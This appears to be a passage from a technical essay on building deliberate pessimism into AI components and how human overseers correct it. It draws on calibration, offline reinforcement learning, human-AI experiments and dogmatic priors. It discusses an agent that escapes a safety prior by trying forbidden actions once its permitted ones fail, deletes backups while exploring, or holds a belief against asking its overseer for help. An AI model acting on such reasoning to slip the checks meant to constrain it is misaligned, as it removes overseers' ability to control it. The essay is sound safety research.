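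The method corrects the average error but not the error in each estimate. Adding 21 points to an estimate of 90% gives an impossible 111%. Results that look reasonable can also be wrong. If the planner underrates migrations by 42 points and rates other plans accurately, and the two are equally common, adding 21 points leaves every estimate off by 21 points. To decide about a single plan, the overseer needs a curve or a correction that depends on the input.

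The guarantee also requires that the labelled plans come from the same population as the unlabelled ones and were not used to train the model. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, used housing price data to test what happens when these conditions fail. In one test they trained a model partly on 1,000 labelled cases and used the same cases to correct it. The model's errors on those cases were unusually small, so the correction looked more precise than it was. For three of the four quantities they estimated, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. With separate data for training and correction, the rate returned to about 90%.

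Song and colleagues also made expensive properties more likely to have a label. Every method then gave biased results, including the one that ignored the model and used only the labels. A planner can easily produce biased labels too, because people see outcomes only for plans that went ahead. The overseer can correct for this by reweighting the outcomes if approval depends only on the planner's report and every plan has some chance of going ahead. Under a strict cut-off, plans below it have no chance, so the overseer needs to try a few of them at random where that is safe, or get independent assessments.

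Adding the model's estimates can make the result noisier if they vary widely but hardly track the outcomes. A later version of the method multiplies the estimates by a weight, where 0 ignores the model and 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the corrected mean remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. However, the weight has to be estimated from limited data. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that the model helps only if its correlation with the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2) for n labels, which is 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.24 with 20.

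### How a late correction causes unlearning

A correction can also do harm by reaching some options before others. The clearest case involves conservative Q-learning, which trains a network to give low values to actions that are rare in past records. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that when a system trained this way starts learning from live experience, it often gets worse immediately, then uses much of the new experience to regain the skill it lost. They call the initial loss unlearning.

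Suppose the system has learned to take an action that truly earns 10 but estimates its value pessimistically at 2. While exploring, it tries a poor action that earns 4. The live result raises the poor action's estimate to 4 while the good action's is still 2, so the system switches to the poor one. It switches back only once it has also learned the good action's true value. If every estimate had risen by 8 at once, the ranking would not have changed.

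Nakamoto and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulated robot that had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. Its success rate fell when live learning began and recovered as its average estimate rose to the true range. Switching off the pessimism at the start of live learning did not help. A version that did so fell from an average score of 42 to 29 out of 100 across 11 test tasks.

Their solution is to limit the pessimism during the original training. They require that, in every situation s in the records,

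average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions ≥ V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a, and V(s) is the true value of following some reference policy, usually the one that produced the records. Nakamoto and colleagues call estimates that meet this condition calibrated, a different meaning from the usual one for probabilities. The estimates can still be too low, but not lower than what a known, weaker policy earns.

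Conservative Q-learning has a term that pushes down Q(s, a) for the actions the policy would take. Cal-QL changes one line of code to replace Q(s, a) in that term with the larger of Q(s, a) and V(s). Once an estimate falls below V(s), lowering it further no longer improves the training objective, so the downward push stops. If the recorded policy earned 6 in the example, the good action's estimate would stay at about 6 or higher. An action that earned 4 would then no longer look better than the good action, although one that earned 7 still might.

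Cal-QL had the best final score on 9 of the 11 tasks. The table shows scores before and after live learning, including two tasks on which the original method got worse.

| Task | Conservative Q-learning | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 55 → 13 | 79 → 99 |
| Kitchen tasks, mixed records | 56 → 50 | 38 → 80 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 44 → 90 |

Cal-QL also lost the least reward during live learning on 8 of the 11 tasks. It helped most when the records covered a narrow range of behaviour. With more varied records, the original method's estimates were already high enough, and the two methods performed about equally well.

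### Later work on moving to live learning

Cal-QL kept training on the old records alongside the new data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested training on the new data alone. On one kitchen task, conservative Q-learning's success rate fell almost to zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, then recovered, but barely rose above its starting level.

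Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a "downward spiral" in which the estimates for unfamiliar actions are far too low, and training spreads these errors to the new experiences that lead to those actions. They first run the trained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps, then use an ordinary learning method without pessimism, starting from the data collected in those steps. Their system learned faster and scored higher than existing methods, including those that kept the old records.

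No single method works best everywhere. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that designers preserve either the trained policy or the recorded behaviour, whichever performs better. The rule's predictions were correct in 45 of 63 settings and completely wrong in 3. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), live learning with Cal-QL improved the policy in more cases than two alternatives did, but its final policies were worse in every environment.

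Other researchers create new value estimates instead of repairing the old ones. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function for the live phase. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep only the trained policy and prepare a new value function during a short warm-up.

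Pessimism is not the only reason to do this. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* that even ordinary pretrained values gave little or no advantage over random ones on six robot tasks, and sometimes did harm. The pretrained values described the old policy, but the system needed values for the better policy it was about to learn. Correcting the values may not be enough. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup (2026) trace part of the problem to the policy. Without the old records, a policy that keeps imitating its data ends up imitating its own limited recent experience.

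### When the record goes out of date

A correction that was right when the designer measured it can become wrong if the inputs change. Lee and colleagues compare what different corrections assume will stay the same. The table shows three of these corrections applied to the strict judge, which accepts 60% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. The designer measured each correction when 70% of the answers were correct, and the last column shows the result when only 30% are.

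| Correction | What must stay the same | Result at 70% | Result at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.5% | 21.5% |
| Add the average gap of 26.5 points | The average gap | 70% | 48% |
| Use the past share of correct answers among those accepted and those rejected | Those two shares | 70% | 60% |
| Invert the judge's acceptance rates | The two acceptance rates | 70% | 30% |

Only the last correction still works, because the judge has not changed. The second and third now make the answers look much better than they are. The third is the yes-or-no version of a recalibration curve, so a curve can fail in the same way when good plans become rarer.

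Inverting the acceptance rates fails if those rates change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions using one set of acceptance rates for both. The first model was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the corrected scores put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell the first model's correct answers from its incorrect ones but did better with the second model's. A correction based on human labels for each model's own answers put the first model ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

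Retraining the component can have a similar effect. Suppose a planner subtracts 1 from the log-odds of its estimates, but after an update it subtracts only 0.4. If its estimate before the subtraction is 70%, an overseer who still adds 1 will get 81%. The outdated correction makes a pessimistic system optimistic, and the overseer can't detect this from the corrected figure alone.

Different checks catch different changes:

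- After every update, engineers can run the component on a fixed set of cases and compare the reports with the earlier ones. This reveals a change in the component but not in the world.
- They can compare recent inputs with those used to measure the correction. Song and colleagues suggest standard statistical tests for this, but the tests can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.
- They can compare corrected figures with new outcomes from randomly chosen cases. This can detect any change that affects the average error, but it is slow. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting a drift of 5 points takes about 250 outcomes.

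Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims if the rates differ. Passing this check does not prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the differences in the judge's error rates between two models were small enough to be due to chance, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put one model 8.9 points behind the other, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

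The code that applies the correction can also check the model's version and skip the correction if the version doesn't match the record. The overseer then receives the uncorrected pessimistic figure until someone measures the distortion again. This is a good fallback only where the system can safely wait.

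## Leaving the correction to people

When no formula corrects a distorted figure, the overseer has to correct it mentally. They see 46%, remember that the planner's estimates are too low, and treat the plan as having a 70% chance of success. Experiments suggest that people can learn to do this from plenty of feedback, but that telling them about the error is not enough.

### Telling people which way the AI errs

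*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 126 people each. Participants looked at photos and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer with its stated confidence, and could change their own answer. People working alone were right 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

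Everyone had ten practice photos, followed by 30 more without feedback. In the first experiment, nobody told participants about any error in the AI's confidence. In the second, participants read before practising that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice photo they learned whether their answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

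| AI's average confidence | Noticed the error, without help | Noticed the error, with help | Accuracy gain, without help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people thought the underconfident AI's figures were about right, and they rejected more of its correct advice. The distortion probably did so much harm because it lowered the AI's stated confidence past the point at which its advice was worth taking. Someone who is right 65% of the time has reason to switch to an answer rated at 70%, but not to one rated at 60%. The drop from 70% to 60% is a shift of only 0.44 in log-odds, less than half the shift of 1 in the earlier examples.

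With help, most people noticed the error in the AI's confidence, but they kept rejecting good advice and their results hardly improved. They came to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. Users of the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often when they had help, but they also rejected correct advice more often.

A record stating that a component's estimates are too low may therefore do little to help the person who reads it. However, these participants knew only the direction of the error. The explanation they read described an AI that reports 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. They could not learn the true size from ten practice photos either, because the AI's success rate over ten photos has a standard error of about 14 points. Nobody received a precise instruction such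 as "add ten points", which might have worked better.

### Learning from feedback

People do much better when they see many outcomes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, with its confidence. Participants decided whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could use only the AI's stated confidence to decide.

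For one group, the researchers subtracted 1 from the log-odds of every confidence score, as in the running example. They didn't tell participants about this or the other distortions. The table shows how often people judged the AI correctly.

| AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| 1 subtracted from the log-odds | 62% | 88% |
| 1 added to the log-odds | 55% | 87% |
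| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

With the pessimistic AI, the best rule was to accept any answer with a stated confidence above about 25%, instead of the usual 50%. The learning model that Li and Steyvers fitted to people's choices implies a cut-off of about 29% by the last trial, so people had made most of the correction without any explanation.

The reversed scale was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the group with that scale were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of each other group. A designer who leaves the correction to people should therefore choose a distortion that keeps estimates in the same order. A penalty that depends on the amount of data can change the order, and the experiment did not test whether people can learn to allow for such a penalty.

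The conditions were also unusually favourable. An ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence to judge correctly whether 97% of its answers were right or wrong. Feedback was immediate, whereas someone approving a database migration may wait months to learn whether it succeeded. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

People can't learn a correction if the error has no consistent direction. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. When the AI's confidence matched its correctness, the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 points. When the AI was confident about wrong answers and unsure about right ones, the gain was only 2 points, and people often rejected correct advice that came with low confidence. Each participant saw a mix of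 both kinds of advice, so adding a fixed amount to the stated confidence would not have helped.

An AI's stated confidence can also affect how people judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another randomised experiment, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's and could stay there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced this effect. An overseer who works with a pessimistic planner for long enough might come to underrate their own judgment, and correcting the planner's output would not fix that.

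### Confidence fitted to the user

Distorting the confidence an AI reports can also improve people's decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, first measured how people respond to advice, then calculated what confidence to show them.

Their data came from 246 people, who gave nearly 8,000 answers across four tasks. Participants marked an answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. The method has three steps:

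1. Train a small neural network to predict whether a person will move the marker at all after seeing the advice. People did so about half the time.
2. Train another to predict how far they will move it.
3. Use both networks to find the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers.

If the AI's original log-odds in favour of its answer are A, the display uses α × A + β instead. The recommended answer never changes. The number α stretches or shrinks the differences in confidence, and β sets the minimum confidence displayed. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, an answer with an original confidence just over 50% appears at about 73%. The fitted curve had a large β, so it made the AI look more confident than it was.

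In a new test, 50 Americans per task saw either the original or the distorted confidence. The distortion improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks, and helped most where the advice was most accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues then used the same curve with British participants on two of the tasks.

| Task | People alone | Advice alone | Extra accuracy from the distortion, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 63.7% | 90.1% | 8.5 points |
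| City in a photo | 70.7% | 87.5% | 1.7 points |
| Sarcasm in online comments | 72.7% | 78.1% | not tested |
| Income level from census data | 70.1% | 78.1% | not tested |

This distortion helped because it was fitted to a mistake people were making. Suppose someone takes advice only if the AI is at least 10 points more confident than they are. They are 70% sure of their answer, and the AI is correctly 75% sure of a different one. They keep the worse answer, but would switch if the display showed 81%. By contrast, Li and colleagues raised or lowered the AI's average confidence by 10 points without regard to how people would respond.

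The quality of the advice also differed. On the paintings, it was 26 points more accurate than people alone, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more often would help. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the AI was only 5 points more accurate than people, and exaggerating its confidence did harm.

Another test on the paintings supports this explanation. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed some people the same very high confidence for every answer. Adjusted for differences in first answers, their accuracy rose by 29.1 points, compared with 28.5 with the fitted curve and 19.0 with the original confidence. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from persuading people to follow a better adviser, and little from telling them which answers were more reliable.

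A pessimistic display could help in the same way if overseers trust a component too much. The designer would have to measure how much they overtrust it and choose the distortion to match. But Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users, and consider it currently unsuitable for practical use. They also assume that people's responses stay the same. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment adapted within 50 trials, so a distortion fitted to new users could be wrong for experienced ones.

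A designer can instead fit the AI's confidence to the user while keeping it accurate. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes an online card game in which an AI advised 703 people. The researchers adjusted the AI's confidence by multicalibration, which here means making it accurate at each level of the user's confidence as well as overall. This made the advice more useful. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that the best way to use the advice can be learned more efficiently if the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with the user's.

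### Warnings about biased advisers

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who take advice from someone with a conflict of interest, such as a doctor paid by a drug company. In the best-known experiment, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value.

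Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For half of the groups with this conflict, a bold note under the adviser's suggestion disclosed it. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table gives averages from Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

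| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but the gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount the advice, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), the estimators correctly expected the advice to be too high but badly underestimated how much too high it was.

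The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because people tended to underestimate what was in the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset that. Individual guesses were less accurate with disclosure than without it. Earnings also fell, though the drop was just short of statistical significance.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used information about houses, which people could judge more accurately. The four houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested an average of $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Disclosure made estimators discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but the advice had risen by $19,000. Estimators who received the disclosure earned about a third less than those who did not.

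Much of this harm came from advisers who changed their advice. A fixed distortion doesn't grow when someone discloses it, although a model might learn to exaggerate in response. Suppose the advisers had stayed at $236,000 and the estimators had still subtracted $25,600, as they did after disclosure. Their guesses would have averaged about $210,500, closer to the truth than the $221,000 guessed without disclosure. This calculation is rough because people may discount extreme advice more heavily, but it suggests that disclosure could work better for a fixed distortion than for a human adviser's bias.

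In another, less encouraging experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others from someone who wanted them to answer too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and students' answers still shifted towards the figure. An overseer who knows that 46% is too low may similarly settle on a number too close to 46%.

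Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow biased advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers recommended the worse of two gambles because they would profit from it. The share of people who took the bad advice rose from 52% without disclosure to 81% when advisers disclosed their interest, even though people trusted the advice less. People felt pressure to help the adviser and were uncomfortable refusing. This pressure was weaker when an outside source secretly told them about the conflict, and is probably weaker still when the adviser is software.

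### When disclosure helped

Disclosure had better results in later experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when recipients could punish bad advice. Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

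Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and feedback often revealed that the advice was outside it. A patient rarely gets such clear evidence about a doctor, whose bias may also be unintentional.

This objection is weaker for a documented component, because its designers know the distortion and can give overseers clear feedback. But reputation, punishment and professional norms work by changing the adviser's behaviour, so they don't help an overseer correct a fixed error. Feedback about the error's size could help. In his dissertation, Cain similarly expects disclosure to work for people who know how much to discount, such as experienced investors.

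A second opinion may help too. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to biased advice when they also had unbiased advice, but only when the two arrived together with honest labels and the biased advice was clearly biased. A designer could meet these conditions by showing the distorted and corrected figures side by side, but anyone with a reliable corrected figure could show that one alone.

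### Too many alarms

Pessimism also creates more work for overseers, much of it unnecessary. Suppose a planner requests approval whenever its estimated chance of success is below 80%. It produces 1,000 plans, of which 600 have a 95% chance of success, 300 have 85% and 100 have 60%. With accurate estimates, it requests approval for 100 plans, of which about 40 would fail. If it subtracts 1 from the log-odds of each estimate, it requests approval for 400 plans, of which about 85 would fail. The share of requests that are false alarms, because the plan would have succeeded, rises from 60% to 79%.

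The extra requests are useful only if the overseer keeps examining them carefully. An overseer who catches 90% of the bad plans among the first 100 requests prevents 36 failures. With 400 requests, they have to catch more than 42% of the bad plans to prevent more failures than that. If they get tired, or start approving requests out of habit because most are fine, they may prevent fewer failures than before while reviewing four times as many requests.

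How quickly attention declines depends on the people and the job. The experiments on misstated confidence were too short to show this. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment typically finished in about nine minutes, and those in the experiments by Li and colleagues judged only 40 photos. A designer can measure the decline directly by occasionally inserting plans with known faults and recording how many the overseer catches. If the catch rate falls too far, the designer can reduce the pessimism.

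### What to show the overseer

If a tested formula is available, the system should usually apply it before a person sees the number. The distortion can still affect automatic choices made earlier, such as whether to ask for approval. Li and colleagues likewise consider calibrated confidence the fundamental solution and explanations a fallback for systems that don't have it.

The display should indicate that the correction has already been applied. For example, it might show "70%, corrected", with the original 46% kept in the log. Showing 46% beside the corrected figure would give the overseer a misleading number to anchor on. If the correction is uncertain, the display should include the range, such as the 63% to 76% calculated earlier from 200 past plans.

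An automatic correction added later may duplicate one that experienced overseers already make. Someone who has learned to add 1 to the log-odds would then add it to a figure the system had already corrected. Before changing the display, the designer should explain the change and give overseers new practice cases with feedback.

If a correction depends on a check, the overseer needs to see the lower figure and what would change it, for example "68% until someone tests the backup, 85% if the test passes". The system can apply the correction once it has the test result. This is safer than asking the overseer to remember both the check and the arithmetic.

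Where no formula exists, overseers need practice on cases with known outcomes, and the designer should test them before giving them real decisions. Fifty cases were enough in Li and Steyvers's experiment, but most components will give a much weaker signal, so overseers will need more practice. The display should show the component's record of right and wrong answers separately from its stated confidence, so that overseers who learn to distrust the confidence don't also reject good answers.

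## Whether the distortion survives further learning

A component may keep learning after its designers have distorted it. New evidence may gradually weaken a distortion that is a false belief inside the component, but if the distortion is a line of code that subtracts 1 from the log-odds of each finished estimate, the evidence changes the estimate and not the subtraction.

Suppose a planner assigns a 99% probability to a 40% failure rate for database migrations and 1% to the true rate of 20%, and receives the result of every migration. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the true rate by 0.80/0.60, or 1.33, and each failure multiplies them by 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. After 50 migrations with 10 failures, the two rates are about equally likely. After 100 migrations with 20 failures, the odds favour the true rate by about 95 to 1, and the distortion has almost gone.

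### Merging of opinions

The planner illustrates a general theorem, the merging of opinions, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If a learner gives the true hypothesis some positive weight at the start, then with probability 1 its predictions become almost the same as those of someone who knows the truth. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) applies this to the claim that all ravens are black. If the claim is true, the learner's confidence in it approaches 100%, even though it has only seen a finite number of ravens.

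A learner that gives the truth some initial weight cannot keep making bad forecasts forever, because the probability it gives to any series of observations is at least that weight times the true probability. A forecaster's surprise can be measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the planner starts with a weight of 1% on the truth, its total surprise can exceed that of a perfectly informed forecaster by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however many migrations it sees.

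The theorem's guarantee does not hold if the truth starts with a weight of zero. A planner that considered only the 40% rate would never change its forecast. A designer could make pessimism permanent in this way, but the planner would then also ignore a real rise in failures to 60%.

Cohen and Hutter extend the result to their pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst of its most plausible world-models. Their lemma on the "merging of top opinions" shows that the agent's pessimism about what it observes does not persist once its average forecast is accurate. For any pessimism setting β below 1, the largest gap between the true predictions and those of the world-models it still considers plausible shrinks to zero with probability 1. Roughly, each world-model either converges on the true predictions or loses its weight and eventually drops out of the plausible set.

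However, what the agent observes depends on what it does. Suppose it always follows a familiar plan, and two world-models make the same predictions about that plan but different predictions about a novel one. The agent's observations can't distinguish between the two models, so their relative weight never changes. The lemma therefore guarantees that the agent's worst-case value is accurate for the course it follows, but not for courses it never tries. A related lemma covers a policy that the agent imitates only some of the time, such as its mentor's, as long as the chance of imitating it does not shrink to zero.

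### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how stubborn a belief about untried actions can be. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some weight to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. For almost any policy, they construct a starting belief under which AIXI never departs from it. The construction works as follows, with values scaled from 0 to 1:

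1. Start with an ordinary set of weights over all computable environments, and choose any computable policy.
2. Add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary weights predict while the agent follows the policy, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure.
3. Give the added environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture the remaining ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.05, these weights are 95.2% and 4.8%.
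4. While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so the weights stay the same.
5. A departure earns nothing in the added environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so the agent values it at no more than 0.048. If it expects more than 0.05 from the policy, it stays.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the threat of permanent punishment makes the agent conform to any ideology. They meant it as a warning. In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy it conforms to gets every third bit right. The agent keeps earning a third of the possible reward, although it would earn half by guessing at random.

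The agent may stop following the policy once it expects ε or less from it, because it then has little to lose. This should worry a designer who relied on a dogmatic prior for safety, since the agent would become free to try forbidden actions just when its permitted ones had stopped working. Punishment also deters a short-sighted agent less. Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI that cares only about its next reward does succeed at predicting sequences.

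The punishment must also be permanent. In the standard setting where the current state contains all the relevant information, a Bayesian agent's behaviour eventually becomes optimal if every environment it considers lets it recover from any mistake and the agent looks further and further ahead.

Hutter co-wrote both papers, and the twin world-model behind the 2020 safety theorem is much the same device as the added environment in the 2015 warning. Cohen and Hutter also use the theorem to show that the chance of the agent ever taking an action the mentor would never take goes to zero as β approaches 1, provided a computer can recognise such actions within the theorem's limits.

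A belief can survive further learning and still be unsafe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any environment and any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make the policy look optimal and that experience never contradicts. An agent could just as easily keep a harmful belief, such as that asking its overseer for help leads to disaster.

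### A belief that only trials can change

A belief about an untried action can last without threatening permanent ruin. Suppose an agent thinks that an action fails 90% of the time, and holds this belief as a Beta(9,1) distribution. In effect, it starts with nine imaginary failures and one imaginary success, and adds real results to them. Without trials, the forecast stays at 90%. If the agent sees 40 trials with 4 failures, it becomes

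(9 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 26%.

An agent that tries the action on 1% of its steps needs about 4,000 steps to get those 40 trials. The table shows how the result depends on the strength of the belief when the action's true failure rate is 10%.

| Starting belief | Forecast after 40 trials with 4 failures | Trials until the forecast is 20% | Steps needed at 1% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9,1) | 26% | 70 | 7,000 |
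| Beta(90,10) | 67% | 700 | 70,000 |
| Beta(900,100) | 87% | 7,000 | 700,000 |

A stronger belief only delays the change. A Beta distribution spreads its weight over a continuous range of failure rates, so it gives no single rate positive weight, and the strongest form of merging does not apply. Forecasts for the next few trials still converge on the truth, as Leike shows for a similar rule.

A Bayesian agent may also try an action to check whether its belief about that action is wrong. Suppose a familiar action succeeds 60% of the time, and success is worth 1 unit. If the agent expects the other action to succeed 10% of the time, trying it once loses 0.50 units on average. Under Beta(9,1), the chance that the other action's true success rate exceeds 60% is only about 1 in 3,800. Even if one trial revealed the true rate, the expected gain would be only 0.00001 units for each later use, so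 the trial would be worthwhile only if the agent expected about 48,000 later uses. If the other action in fact succeeds 90% of the time, an agent that expects fewer uses never discovers this and loses an average of 0.30 units at every step.

An overseer who corrects this agent needs to know how much it has learned. At first, lowering the log-odds of failure by 4.39 correctly turns the agent's estimate of 90% into 10%. After the 40 trials, the same correction turns 26% into 0.4%, which is far too optimistic. If the record contains the imaginary trials and the system logs the real ones, the overseer can instead remove the imaginary ones at any stage, which here leaves 4 failures in 40 trials, or 10%.

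### How exploration removes the effect

Agents can escape a dogmatic prior if they explore more than their expected reward justifies. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its weights, acts for a while as if it were real, then draws again. In the example with ε = 0.05, about one draw in 21 comes from the ordinary mixture, where departing from the policy may look attractive. If the agent departs even once and later receives any nonzero reward, that refutes the added environment.

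Leike proves that, with Thompson sampling, the value of the agent's policy converges to the best possible value. Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward can also learn the value of actions they do not take. BayesExp combines the two aims by exploring whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and pursuing reward otherwise.

Exploration of this kind removes the safety along with the distortion. According to Leike and Hutter, BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can even meet their standard of long-run optimality by entering a trap, where the rewards are low but the best remaining policy is easy to learn. If a false belief is meant to stop an agent from deleting every backup, the agent proves it wrong by deleting them, which is what the designer wanted to prevent.

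Ordinary training often explores too little to remove a distorted belief. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that actions given almost no probability during offline training may be hard to recover later. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen at each decision, trying it 40 times takes about 40 million decisions. They also cite evidence that later reinforcement learning of large models often mainly reweights existing behaviour, and may narrow its range further.

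Ni and colleagues consider this a loss, because missing data about an action is not evidence that it is bad. They want offline training to preserve uncertainty about which environment the agent is in, so that the agent can explore, remember what happened and correct itself. They add that such an agent can still be risk-averse. The unlearning seen in conservative Q-learning is a different problem, because it comes from an uneven correction rather than a belief that persists despite evidence.

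### Where pessimism can last

An agent can stay pessimistic about actions it never tries. Its pessimism about routine outcomes will fade if it learns from those outcomes and assigns the truth some probability to begin with. A designer who wants a planner to avoid deleting backups could therefore give it a lasting belief that deleting them ends badly. To make the planner cautious about ordinary migrations, the designer would do better to raise the threshold for approval or subtract from the finished estimate.

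"Untried" has to mean untried by anyone whose results the agent sees. If 100 copies of an agent share their records and each tries an action on 1% of its steps, they collect 40 trials in about 40 steps, while one agent alone would need about 4,000. A single agent could get the same evidence by reading another company's records. If it counted each outside trial as a tenth of one of its own because it thought the other company's systems were different, those 40 trials would lower its forecast from 90% to 67% instead of to 26%.

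Having many agents does not help if none of them tries the action. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies agents who learn from one another's choices and results but each act only for their own immediate benefit. The group can fail to learn which option is better even if every member updates correctly by Bayes' rule. This holds for initial Beta beliefs that differ between agents and are unrelated to the true rewards. A designer who wants a shared pessimistic belief to last therefore has to consider the agent most willing to experiment, since one agent that keeps experimenting can supply evidence to all the others.

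Reasoning can also weaken a belief that the agent has never tested. Suppose an agent has never carried out a three-step recovery plan, but has performed each step hundreds of times with 98% success. If the steps are independent, the plan should succeed about 94% of the time. The agent can then keep believing that the plan fails 90% of the time only if it thinks combining the steps is itself dangerous. Beliefs about actions unlike anything the agent has done are harder to weaken by reasoning.

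A dogmatic prior is hard to correct with evidence, because everything the agent has seen is consistent with an environment that punishes departures from a particular policy. But a reasoner might question the prior itself. Describing that environment requires describing the policy too, so a prior that favours simple explanations would give that environment little weight. Leike and Hutter consider dogmatic priors unnatural, although they found no objective way to choose a natural one. AIXI never re-examines its prior, but a language model might if it can discuss why it expects a disaster.

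### Fully updated deference

Some proposals make an AI cautious by leaving it uncertain about what people want. In an assistance game, the AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. If the person reaches for the off switch, the AI treats this as evidence that it has misunderstood those preferences, and lets the person switch it off.

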